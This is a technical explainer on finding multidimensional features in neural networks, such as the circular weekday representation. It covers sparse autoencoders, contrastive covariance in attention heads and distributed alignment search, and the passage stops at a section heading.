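# Finding multidimensional features in neural networks without specifying them in advance

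## What is a multidimensional feature?

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to work out which properties of the input those numbers represent, and in what form. They call these properties features. For most of the field's short history, they have looked for each feature along a single line in the space of possible number lists, but some features do not fit on a line. In several language models, for example, the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle, which takes two dimensions. A multidimensional feature is one that takes up two or more dimensions and does not split into simpler features.

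### Activations and directions

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an image model splits a picture into patches. At each layer, the network computes a vector of d numbers for each token or patch, called its activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the main activations form the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at one token. Both read from the stream and add their output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that the stream at any layer therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added. Because an activation is already a sum, it is reasonable to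 try to break it down into a sum of simpler parts.

An activation is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a line through the origin, and the dot product of an activation with a unit vector along that line measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The combinations of two directions form a plane through the origin, and more generally the combinations of a few directions form a subspace. The rank of a feature is the number of independent dimensions it occupies. Features need not align with the d individual coordinates, so researchers have to find the meaningful directions. One could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the model computes.

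The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that such directions exist. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it its modern form, in which each feature has a direction and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. In symbols, x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where x is the activation, φᵢ is a direction and αᵢ is a strength. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

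In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Their counterexamples to the strong form include the circular representation of weekdays. The weak form is hard to refute, and they argue that any claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. In one of their examples, a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When researchers redefined the feature as "my piece" or "your piece", accuracy rose to 99 per cent, although the activations had not changed.

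A second ambiguity matters more here. Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual wording combines two claims: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly. Linear behavior means that the activation for two features together is the sum of their separate contributions, and that a stronger feature is a longer vector. Olah considers the linearity claim much deeper. If features have several dimensions but still add and scale, most existing methods will work with small changes, but very few will work if features do not add. Research on multidimensional features still assumes linearity and drops only the claim that features are one-dimensional.

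### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, an activation of d numbers could hold only d features. Superposition is the idea that networks hold far more by letting the directions overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored additional ones at oblique angles. This overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but rarely active features seldom interfere with each other. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. Single neurons in these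 models do respond to several unrelated things, as superposition would predict, but this can also happen in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

The standard tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has three parts:

- An encoder maps an activation h to a code z = ReLU(Wh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The code is several times longer than the activation. With d = 4,096 and an expansion factor of 8, it has 32,768 entries.
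- The code is sparse, meaning that almost all its entries are zero for any one activation.
- A decoder rebuilds the activation as ĥ = Dz. Each column of D is a learned direction, or atom, so the reconstruction is a sum of a few atoms, each weighted by its entry in the code.

Training minimises the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the absolute values of the code's entries and pushes most of them to zero, more strongly when λ is larger. Counting the non-zero entries would be more direct, but a count has no useful gradient. Some variants instead keep a fixed number of entries and discard the rest. Researchers also fix the length of every atom at one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking its code and lengthening its atoms to match, without making the code any sparser.

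This process uses no labels, so researchers work out what an atom represents afterwards, by looking at the inputs for which its entry is large. But the one-dimensional view is built into the design, because each atom has its own entry in the code and nothing in the loss marks two atoms as parts of one feature.

Features also matter in attention heads. A head multiplies each token's activation by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, all of much lower dimension than the activation. The score between token t and token s is the dot product of t's query with s's key, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax turns the scores for t into positive weights that sum to one. The head sums the values using those weights, maps the result back to d dimensions and adds it to the residual stream at t. Since a score is a dot product, it splits into contributions from different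 subspaces of queries and keys. For example, one such subspace might raise the score when two tokens name the same day. A feature in this query-key space concerns a pair of tokens, while a feature of an activation concerns a single token.

### Seven days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the weekday circle in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, by a search that starts from the atoms of sparse autoencoders. In its ideal form, day number α sits at the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)). Counting from Monday as zero, the coordinates are these:

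| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tuesday | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Wednesday | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| Thursday | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| Friday | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| Saturday | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| Sunday | 0.623 | −0.782 |

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured fairly close gaps of 44 to 60 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B, but found that the days function in the model as seven separate states rather than points on a continuous ring.

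A single direction cannot preserve the circular order of the weekdays. The first coordinate alone gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, and likewise Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The second coordinate keeps all seven apart but puts them in the order Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday. Any other line has a similar problem, because the circle's projection onto it goes out and comes back, so the two halves of the week cover the same range of values. Arithmetic on the days also needs both coordinates. Moving one day forward rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees, which turns a first coordinate a and a second coordinate b into 0.623a − 0.782b and 0.782a + 0.623b. Each new coordinate depends on both old ones, and this is true for every choice of axes because a rotation by this angle leaves no line in place.

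The two coordinates depend on each other, so they are not two separate one-dimensional features. The table has four different first coordinates and seven different second coordinates. If they were independent, all 28 combinations could occur, but only seven do. For example, when the first coordinate is 0.623, the second can only be 0.782 or −0.782. If all days are equally common, one coordinate carries about 1.95 bits of information about the other, and rotating the axes cannot reduce this figure.

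The circle is probably not an accident of training. The months form a similar circle. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that this symmetry produces the circle in word-embedding models. Such a proof can explain why the shape is there, but only experiments on a model can show whether the model computes with it.

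### Reducible and irreducible features

The weekday argument generalises into a definition. Engels and colleagues treat a feature f as a function that assigns a vector to each input on which the feature is active, so that running through many inputs gives a cloud of points. They then look for a rotation and a shift of the coordinates that split the vector into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some such change of coordinates makes the cloud satisfy at least one of two conditions:

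- It is separable: a and b are statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- It is a mixture: in some fraction of cases b is exactly zero and only a varies, and the remaining cases never overlap with these. The cloud then consists of two features that do not occur together, at least one of them of lower dimension.

A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift can reduce it. A true multidimensional feature is an irreducible feature with two or more dimensions.

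A unit circle with points all the way round is irreducible. Rotating the circle leaves it unchanged, so every choice of axes is equivalent. If one coordinate is a, the other must be plus or minus √(1 − a²), so the two are not independent. The circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, so no line holds a positive share of the cloud.

Two independent scalars fail the first condition. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of a place, which nearly always occur together but count as two features because knowing one is supposed to give no information about the other. The example is loose, since coastlines make the two somewhat dependent. The search over rotations matters because a network may store two independent quantities along tilted axes, where they look correlated. It also means that any Gaussian cloud is separable, whatever its shape,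 because some rotation always makes its coordinates independent.

The definition needs its second condition because of mutually exclusive features. Suppose one feature puts points along the horizontal axis, another puts points along the vertical axis, and the two never occur together. The coordinates are far from independent, since one must be zero whenever the other is non-zero. But the cloud of points is plainly a mixture of two lines. The paper's example is "breed of dog", if each breed has its own direction.

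Weekdays are as mutually exclusive as breeds, since no token means both Monday and Tuesday, but they are arranged differently. With one direction per day, the week would take seven dimensions and split into seven features. The circle fits the week into two dimensions and places each day next to its neighbours. Even so, seven exact points would strictly fail the definition, because a line through any two of them contains two-sevenths of the points. The definition assumes points spread over a region. Real activations for a weekday do scatter somewhat, but weekdays, the field's running example, meet the definition only on a generous reading.

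Real data never satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations; for a plane, they tried 1,000 angles. A value near zero means the feature splits into independent parts. The ε-mixture index is the largest fraction of points that fits inside a thin band around a straight line, where ε sets the width of the band relative to the spread of the points. At ε = 0.1, which they used for the weekdays, an evenly filled circle scores about 22 per cent, and two equally common exclusive features score at least 50 per cent. The procedures handle only two dimensions. The scores also turn a yes-or-no definition into a matter of degree, and Engels and colleagues concede that the degree may be subjective.

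The other, more fundamental limitation they name is that the definition is statistical, not causal. It describes how points are distributed, so a network could in principle contain an irreducible circle that no later layer uses. They also considered a causal definition, in which a subspace qualifies if swapping its contents between two prompts always swaps the model's answers, and is irreducible if it does not divide into smaller subspaces that work separately. They set this aside because it requires choosing a set of prompts, and so guessing what to look for. The statistical definition can be used for discovery because it requires no such guess, but anything found with it is only a candidate until someone has tested it on the model.

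### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

With features of several dimensions, the linear representation hypothesis needs a new formula. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call theirs the additive mixture of manifolds. A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape, such as a circle or a bent sheet, on which the activations for one concept appear to lie. The model is

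x = Σ mᵢ, summed over i in S,

where S is the small set of features active on this input and mᵢ is a point on the manifold of feature i. For the word "Tuesday" in a sentence about trains, one term would be the Tuesday point on the weekday circle, and others might stand for travel or for the word's grammatical role. If every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin, the formula becomes the old hypothesis again. Superposition occurs when the ranks of all the subspaces add up to more than d.

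*How to track your tangent space* (2026) calls nearly the same picture the "weak linear representation hypothesis", but Lee and colleagues use that term for something else. The picture is a working assumption. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) adopt it as a hypothesis about activations and don't claim that real activations obey it exactly.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d, and Engels and colleagues proved that the same is true of nearly perpendicular subspaces. However, the exponent in their guarantee shrinks with the square of the largest rank. If the guarantee is close to the true limit, training should strongly favor low-rank features in a network that has to store many of them.

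Applying the formula to a given activation requires finding which features are present and where on each manifold the activation lies. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) writes these as separate factors. Each active feature contributes ρv, where the number ρ gives its presence and the unit vector v, which varies within the feature's subspace, gives the position on its manifold. For "Tuesday", a positive ρ means that a weekday is present, and v identifies which one. Fel and colleagues stress that presence should be sparse, since few features are active at once, while position should be free to vary in all the dimensions of an active feature. The penalty in a standard sparse autoencoder applies to every entry of the code in the same way, so it doesn't distinguish presence from position.

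A feature's rank can be higher than the dimension of its shape. A circle is a one-dimensional curve but spans a plane, and other curves may bend through more dimensions. When Modell and colleagues plotted the weekday and month loops of Mistral 7B in three dimensions, they saw the loops weave up and down in the third, which the usual two-dimensional plots hide. They suggest this happens because later layers read activations mostly through linear operations, which can extract more functions of position from a curve that bends through more dimensions. Intensity can also add a dimension. In the weekday activations that Engels and colleagues extracted, the largest variation was in the overall strength of the feature, and the circle appeared only in the second and third components, so the whole object resembles a cone. This feature, the best-studied multidimensional one, therefore has rank two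 as an ideal circle and rank three as a cone, and the weaving may add more.

Someone studying a new model has even less information, only the sums x. They don't know the features, how many there are, or the rank of each, and an error in one of these leads to errors in the others. If a method allows too few dimensions for a feature, it splits the circle into pieces that look like separate features, and if it allows too many, it merges the circle with whatever is next to it. There is also no list of the true features to check the result against.

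## How do subspace methods work when the categories are chosen by hand?

The most direct way to find a feature's subspace is to choose the feature first. Researchers collect examples that have the chosen property and examples that don't, hold everything else constant, and look for the part of the network's vectors that differs between the two groups. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to attention heads. An attention score is a single number, so it shows how strongly a head connects two tokens but not why. For example, a head might attend to the word "jam" because of its meaning or its position in a list. The paper's method, contrastive covariance, finds separate subspaces of the query-key space for such features and estimates the rank of each. It requires no training, but researchers have to supply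 suitable pairs of tokens for every feature they want to find.

### Matched and mismatched keys

For each query q, researchers choose two keys. The matched key k⁺ comes from a token that has the same value of the chosen property as the query, and the mismatched key k⁻ comes from a token with a different value. In every other respect the two keys should be alike. Averaging over many such triples gives two matrices:

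C⁺ = E[q k⁺ᵀ] and C⁻ = E[q k⁻ᵀ]

The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the query's i-th coordinate and the key's j-th coordinate. The diagonal entries add up to the average dot product, which is the attention score before scaling, so the matrix contains the score and much more detail. Lee and colleagues call these matrices covariances, but the term is loose because they do not subtract the averages of q and k.

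The method then computes the difference ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. Any interaction that is equally strong in both groups cancels, leaving the part that depends on the match. A singular value decomposition writes ΔC as a sum of terms σuvᵀ. In each term, u is a direction in query space, v is the corresponding direction in key space, and the singular value σ is the strength of the connection between them.

The squares of the singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm of ΔC, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's rank, r, as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 99 per cent of this total. The first r directions u span the feature's subspace for queries, and the first r directions v span its subspace for keys. The two subspaces can differ because a head computes queries and keys with different weight matrices.

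### A small case

Suppose an attention head has three dimensions and all its weight maps are identity matrices, so its queries and keys are lists of feature values. Feature A has two coordinates, each either 1 or −1, so it has four possible values. Feature B has one such coordinate. All values are equally common, and A and B are independent. The aim is to find A.

For the query (1, −1, 1), the matched key starts with (1, −1), and the mismatched key starts with (1, 1), (−1, −1) or (−1, 1). The third coordinate is either 1 or −1 and is the same in both keys. The first two coordinates add 2 to the score of the matched key. They add 0, 0 or −2, respectively, to the score of the mismatched key, an average of −2/3.

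Now the matrices. In matched pairs, each coordinate of A meets itself, and the product is always 1. In mismatched pairs, the key's value of A is on average −1/3 of the query's value. This is because the four possible values sum to zero, so the three that differ from the query's must sum to its negative. Products of two different coordinates average zero. The coordinate for B contributes some amount c, which is the same for both groups. With diag listing the entries on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, the result is

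C⁺ = diag(1, 1, c), C⁻ = diag(−1/3, −1/3, c), ΔC = diag(4/3, 4/3, 0).

The singular values are 4/3, 4/3 and 0. The first accounts for half of the squared Frobenius norm, and the first two account for all of it. The rank is therefore 2, and the subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, which contains A.

In a trained head, the weight matrices rotate and stretch the features, so ΔC is the same 4/3 block multiplied on each side by the map that carries A into query space or key space. The rank remains 2 unless the head shrinks one direction so much that it falls within the 1 per cent that the threshold ignores. The paper's derivation also assumes that the two features are independent and average to zero, which researchers can guarantee in an artificial task but not in a language model.

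### Heads with designed features

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads for which they knew the right answer. In each trial, a head receives 16 vectors of 32 numbers. Each vector is the sum of two feature values, a "payload" (one of ten class labels) and noise. Another vector, the selector, has no payload but carries the same two feature values as one of the 16, encoded by different random matrices. The head has to use the selector to find the matching vector and output its payload. Each feature value is a list of binary or normally distributed numbers, and the length of the list is the feature's true rank.

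They trained heads with 8 dimensions on features of rank 2 to 6, and heads with 16 dimensions on features of rank 4 to 12. The heads reached 99 per cent accuracy, except for 8-dimensional heads with continuous features, which reached only about 85 per cent. Whenever a head had enough dimensions for both features, the method recovered the two ranks correctly. It also recovered the features' shapes. In a 16-dimensional head with features of rank 3 and 5, the keys and queries projected onto the three-dimensional subspace clustered at the same eight corners of a cube, as expected for three binary coordinates. The continuous features produced a round cloud.

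To test whether the heads used these subspaces, the researchers swapped only the parts of the keys at the correct position and another position that lay in a feature's subspace. Across 51,200 test samples, swapping the parts for both features moved all the attention to the other position. Swapping random subspaces of the same size moved much less. This control is weak when the two subspaces together have almost as many dimensions as the head, because swapping random subspaces of that size then swaps nearly the whole keys.

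When the features' ranks add up to more than the head's dimensions, the head stores the features in superposition and the method no longer recovers their true ranks. Lee and colleagues saw this overlap in the head's weights, which connected coordinates of one feature in the query with coordinates of the other in the key. They suspect that the overlap does little harm because softmax gives most of the weight to the highest score, which hides small errors in the rest. Heads in language models have more dimensions, typically 128, but nobody knows how many features they have to hold, and Lee and colleagues did not determine how often real heads use superposition.

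### Categories and boxes in language models

For language models, Lee and colleagues chose two behaviors that earlier research had traced to attention heads. Some heads, called filter heads, pick out the items of a requested category from a list. Others link an object to the box that contains it. The researchers studied both behaviors in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and repeated the interventions in Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

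The category prompts contained lists with at least five items from each category and ended with a request for one category. The researchers used 2,000 of these prompts to select the three heads that put the most attention on the requested items relative to the other items. The box prompts contained nine statements such as "the jam is in box Z", followed by a question about one of the objects. Nine heads attended to the correct box at least 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for guessing.

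A head can find the right box in more than one way. It can use order: jam is the second object, so the answer is the second box. Or it can use what the researchers call lexical information, the identity of the object itself. Each explanation requires its own pairs. The query always came from the last token of the prompt, and these were the keys and the resulting ranks:

| Feature | Matched key | Mismatched key | Rank |
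|---|---|---|---|
| One category | An item from the requested category | An item from any other category | 1 |
| Order | The box in the same place in the order as the object in question | A box in another place | Usually 2 or 3 |
| Lexical identity | The box of the object in question | The same box in a copy of the prompt with a different object | Usually 9 or 10 |

The prompt pairs must be chosen carefully, as the box examples show. For the order feature, every prompt used the same objects in a different order and asked about the same object, so the object's identity could not cause the difference. The researchers then tested the subspace on questions about other objects. For the lexical feature, they copied the prompt and replaced "jam" with "pen" in both the statement and the question, so that only the object changed and the box kept its letter and place.

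The order feature is a good candidate for a multidimensional feature. Separate directions for nine places would take up eight or nine dimensions, but these heads use only two or three. The rank also levelled off as the researchers used more objects, as expected if it depends on the head rather than the size of the dataset. They did not test whether the two or three dimensions split into independent parts, a test that the definition by Engels and colleagues would require.

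The researchers combined the directions for fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries into one five-dimensional subspace. In each of 1,000 test prompts, they took two keys, such as those of a fruit and an animal, and swapped their parts in this subspace. This moved much more attention to the other item than swapping in a random five-dimensional subspace did, but it didn't move all of it. In the experiment with boxes, swapping either the order part or the lexical part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Random subspaces of the same ranks had almost no effect. These experiments measured attention, so they show what the heads use but not how much the model's final answer depends on it.

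### Dividing up an attention score

A score is linear in the query, so one can cut the query into pieces and calculate what each piece adds. Lee and colleagues first projected the query onto the order subspace. They projected what remained onto the lexical subspace and kept the rest as a third piece:

q = q_order + q_lexical + q_rest

The dot products of the three pieces with a key add up exactly to the original score for that key. If the order and lexical subspaces overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever subspace comes first. The researchers put the order subspace first because it has fewer dimensions.

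In the illustrative prompt, the head relied more on lexical identity than on order, although the paper notes that this may only reflect the higher rank of the lexical subspace. Dividing the score by subspace also exposed errors that the final attention weights can hide. One wrong box received part of its score through the order subspace, and another through the lexical subspace.

Neither mechanism explained all of the score, even when the two were combined. The remainder measures how incomplete the explanation is, but doesn't identify what is missing. Some of it may come from a third mechanism, described in earlier research, in which the model has already computed the answer and the head searches directly for that box. The researchers built no pairs for this mechanism, so any contribution from it would mostly be in the remainder, along with the contributions of any features nobody has thought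 of.

### Other methods that need a hypothesis or labels

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, the standard supervised method for activations. The method requires a causal hypothesis, written as a small program with named variables, that the network might be implementing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers choose an algorithm before looking for its location in the network.

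To carry out the search, researchers run the network on a base input and a source input. They rotate both activations, swap a few of the base's coordinates for the source's, rotate back and run the rest of the network. The program calculates what the answer to the base input should be when one of the program's variables takes its value from the source. With the network's weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the rotation so that the network's answers match the program's as often as possible. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

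A two-neuron network from the paper shows why the rotation matters. The network computes whether two inputs p and q are both 1. Its neurons are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. If h₁ represented p, then copying h₁ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the output to "true". But the sum is then 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". Rotating the two neurons by 20 degrees gives coordinates that equal p and q, and copying the p coordinate does change the output to "true".

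Geiger and colleagues used this method to examine a network they had trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A program that first checks each pair for equality matched the network in up to 100 per cent of swaps. The best alignment from a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60 per cent. A rival program that stores the identity of the first object scored between 49 and 55 per cent, which is about chance. The original method also requires researchers to set the size of the subspace in advance. A later version, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size along with the rotation.

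Probes and concept erasure require labels instead of a program. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label from an activation, and its weights give a direction. Concept erasure removes the information in activations that lets linear classifiers predict the label. *LEACE* (2023) proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. Its method removes the subspace in which activations covary with the labels and changes the activations as little as possible.

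The labels therefore limit the rank. On the ideal weekday circle, a separate label for each day yields the whole plane. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that with two classes the method never removes more than one direction, so it removes only one if the label just separates the weekend from the other days. The remaining coordinate would still have a different value for each of the seven days, but someone who knew only the two-way label would conclude that the feature was one-dimensional and gone.

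Other methods rely on contrasting prompts. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed *PRISM-Δ* to make a model pay more attention to text that a user has marked. The method uses nearly the same algebra as contrastive covariance. They recorded the key vector of an answer token with the context alone, with a relevant question and with an irrelevant question. They then took the singular value decomposition of the difference between two covariance-like matrices. A hundred synthetic question pairs were enough to build subspaces that matched or beat the best earlier technique in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Those subspaces capture relevance to a question, because that is how the two groups of prompts differed.

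A method described as unsupervised can still depend on categories chosen by hand. LeVi, David and Fomin (2026), in *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, place the same question, such as "Can this object be found in the desert?", before every input and record how the final activation changes. The model's own yes or no answers sort the inputs into two groups, so no one has to label them. The difference between the groups gives a direction, and adding it made two models answer "yes" for 11 or 12 of 12 neutral objects, such as a piano. For a question about whether a prompt was malicious, adding the direction changed none of the 12 answers. The researchers still choose the question, which, in the paper's words, "defines the reasoning feature of interest". The method also summarises each question as one direction, so it would not recover a plane.

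### Which part of the supervision matters

Preparing pairs and correct answers is laborious, and recent results suggest that much of it is unnecessary. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) replaces the program in distributed alignment search with a shorter description. The researcher lists the answers that a variable can produce and gives a rule for how a swap should change them. For a four-choice question, the variable might be the position of the correct option. The list is then the four option labels, and the rule is that the base run should choose the position that the model chose for the source. The method takes the target from the model's own probabilities and uses random pairs instead of hand-made ones.

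They measured how much each ingredient contributed at one layer of the model Gemma 2 2B. With curated pairs and correct answers, swaps produced the expected result 91.4 per cent of the time. With random pairs and the model's own answers, they did so 90.8 per cent of the time, provided the method could use all 383 suitable prompts instead of the 108 in the curated list. Correct answers were still used to select those prompts, but in a separate test, dropping that filter lowered the success rate by less than a percentage point.

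Training a subspace on correct answers can make it worse at transferring the model's own answer when the model is wrong. On a set of science questions, the model answered about 80 per cent correctly. Muratore and Mathis swapped subspaces between questions and looked at 111 cases in which the model had got the source question wrong. A subspace trained on correct answers transferred the model's actual answer in 72.1 per cent of these cases, compared with 85.9 per cent for one trained on the model's own probabilities. Their explanation is that a correct answer describes the task, whereas a swap is meant to transfer the model's state.

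Someone still has to name the variable and its possible values, which may be difficult for an abstract concept. Even for the carry in two-digit addition, the researcher must list which sums have a carry and which don't, and so must know how to do the calculation. The method doesn't help with knowing what to look for, which is harder than labelling.

### What a chosen question makes possible

An advantage of supervised methods is that researchers can use them to test a specific hypothesis and find evidence against it. When the rival program of Geiger and colleagues failed, they had evidence that the network was not storing the first object's identity in the proposed way. They could also test whether the subspace for the equality of one pair contained a smaller subspace for the identity of its first object. It did not, so the network had computed equality as a relation separate from the objects.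 With a method that only lists subspaces, researchers have to test such hypotheses afterwards.

Controls are also easier to design, because the researcher knows what should change and what should stay the same, and can compare the result with a random subspace of the same size. Geiger and colleagues also applied their search to untrained networks. It could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could in very large ones, because they had more random structure to search through. A high score therefore needs such a comparison before it counts as evidence. Subspace swaps can mislead in other ways too.

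Distributed alignment search has a large advantage on variables known in advance. In published results that Muratore and Mathis list for Gemma 2 2B, it reached 93 per cent at its best layer for the position of the correct option in the four-choice task. A method that learns which atoms of a sparse autoencoder to swap reached 65 per cent, and a random subspace reached 33 per cent. Barez and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that, with labelled data, supervised methods often do better than sparse autoencoders at detecting and steering concepts, and don't require choosing a dictionary size or sparsity penalty. They recommend supervision when researchers know which concepts matter, and sparse autoencoders for exploration.

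### What choosing by hand costs

The results depend on how well the pairs control for everything else. In the small case above, suppose the control is slightly imperfect, so that feature B agrees with the query in 60 per cent of matched pairs and 50 per cent of mismatched ones. The third diagonal entry of ΔC is then 0.2 instead of 0, and the two largest singular values account for 98.9 per cent of the squared Frobenius norm. This is just under the threshold, so the method gives a rank of 3 and mistakenly includes B in the subspace for A, with nothing in the output to reveal the error.

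Text allows fairly exact control, since one can replace "jam" with "pen" and leave the rest of the prompt alone, but images rarely do. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives the example of a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, which also differ in style and stroke width. It pairs images so that their embeddings, the vectors the model computes for them, are as close together as possible, which works only if closeness reflects similarity in everything except the number. Some contrasts in text are also inexact. Tokens for fruits differ from tokens for animals, vehicles, drinks and countries in many ways besides being fruit, and comparing them with a different group could give a different direction.

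A less obvious drawback is that the pairs determine what counts as one feature. In their category experiment, for example, Lee and colleagues calculated ΔC for fruits using only prompts that asked for fruits. If all those queries were the same vector, ΔC would be that vector times the difference between two average keys, and a column times a row always has rank 1. In the small case, keeping only queries whose value of A is (1, 1) makes all four entries in the upper-left block of ΔC equal to 4/3. The block then has rank 1, although A still has two dimensions. Real queries for fruits vary with the list that precedes them, but a rank close to 1 is still largely a result of the experiment's design.

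The "category subspace" has five dimensions because of the same choice. Five measured directions almost never lie exactly in a smaller subspace, so choosing five categories produces a five-dimensional span. Applying the procedure to the weekdays, one day at a time, would give seven directions and a seven-dimensional span, even if the days lay almost perfectly on a circle. If the researchers had pooled the queries for all categories into one pair of matrices, the 99 per cent rule would have determined the rank, as it did for order.

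The choice of pairs can also hide divisions that the network makes. In the artificial task, heads with enough room connected each coordinate of a feature in the query only with the same coordinate in the key, so a feature designed with rank 3 worked like three separate features. Engels and colleagues' definition also treats independent coordinates as separate features, and under it feature A in the small case is two features. Contrastive covariance still returned a single feature of rank 3, because the pairs matched or mismatched the value as a whole. Lee and colleagues note this and conclude that a definition chosen by humans may not correspond to the unit that the model uses.

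Geiger and colleagues ran into the same problem in BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A 256-dimensional subspace of the activation appeared to hold the relation between the two words, and swapping its contents between inputs produced the predicted answer every time. But when the researchers searched inside this subspace, they found that it divided almost perfectly into two parts, each holding the identity of one word rather than the relation between them. They discovered this only because they thought of the second hypothesis and tested it.

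The most basic limitation of these methods is that they find only what somebody has anticipated. Lee and colleagues chose both the pairs and the heads based on the behavior they anticipated, keeping only heads that already showed it. Such a study would miss a head that does something nobody has described. The attention that did not move and the unexplained part of the scores suggest that even the selected heads use other features. Lee and colleagues list the reliance on chosen pairs as a limitation and propose unsupervised decomposition of the query-key space as a next step. They note that features of varying rank are one likely difficulty.

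## Can the directions found by a sparse autoencoder be regrouped into subspaces?

One unsupervised way to find a feature's subspace is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder and then sort its atoms, the directions it has learned, into groups. If nobody names the feature in advance, there are no pairs to compare, and the subspace has to be found from the activations alone. Clustering the activations is difficult because each one combines several features and so belongs in several clusters at once. A sparse autoencoder separates the activations into atoms, and if someone could pick out all the atoms that represent weekdays, they would span the plane of the weekday circle.

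### Why a circle takes up many atoms

Two directions span a plane, but a sparse autoencoder usually uses many more atoms to represent a circle because its loss includes a sparsity penalty. Suppose four atoms point along the positive and negative halves of the two axes of the ideal weekday circle. (Each half needs its own atom because the code cannot contain negative numbers.) These atoms can reconstruct every day exactly. Tuesday is 0.623 of one atom plus 0.782 of another, a total weight of 1.405, and the average total over the seven days is 1.27. Seven atoms, one pointing at each day, also reconstruct every day exactly, but only one is active at a time and the total weight is always 1. The seven-atom dictionary therefore has the lower loss, although it represents the circle as seven separate directions.

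In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. The autoencoders slightly reduced their total loss by tiling the circle, which means covering it with more atoms, each active less often.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved two more general results. First, if a feature has more dimensions than the number of atoms that may be active at once, the number of atoms it needs grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. For example, on a full circle with one active atom, keeping the error within 10 per cent of the radius takes 32 atoms, and keeping it within 5 per cent takes 63. Second, if enough atoms may be active, a basis of the subspace is enough to represent the feature, but adding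 more directions inside the subspace still lowers the loss. The second result applies only to autoencoders with the usual penalty on the sum of the code's entries, not to those that keep a fixed number of entries.

The representation of months in Mistral 7B can be highly fragmented. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 atoms that responded to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28 per cent of the set's activation on those names.

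### Grouping atoms by direction

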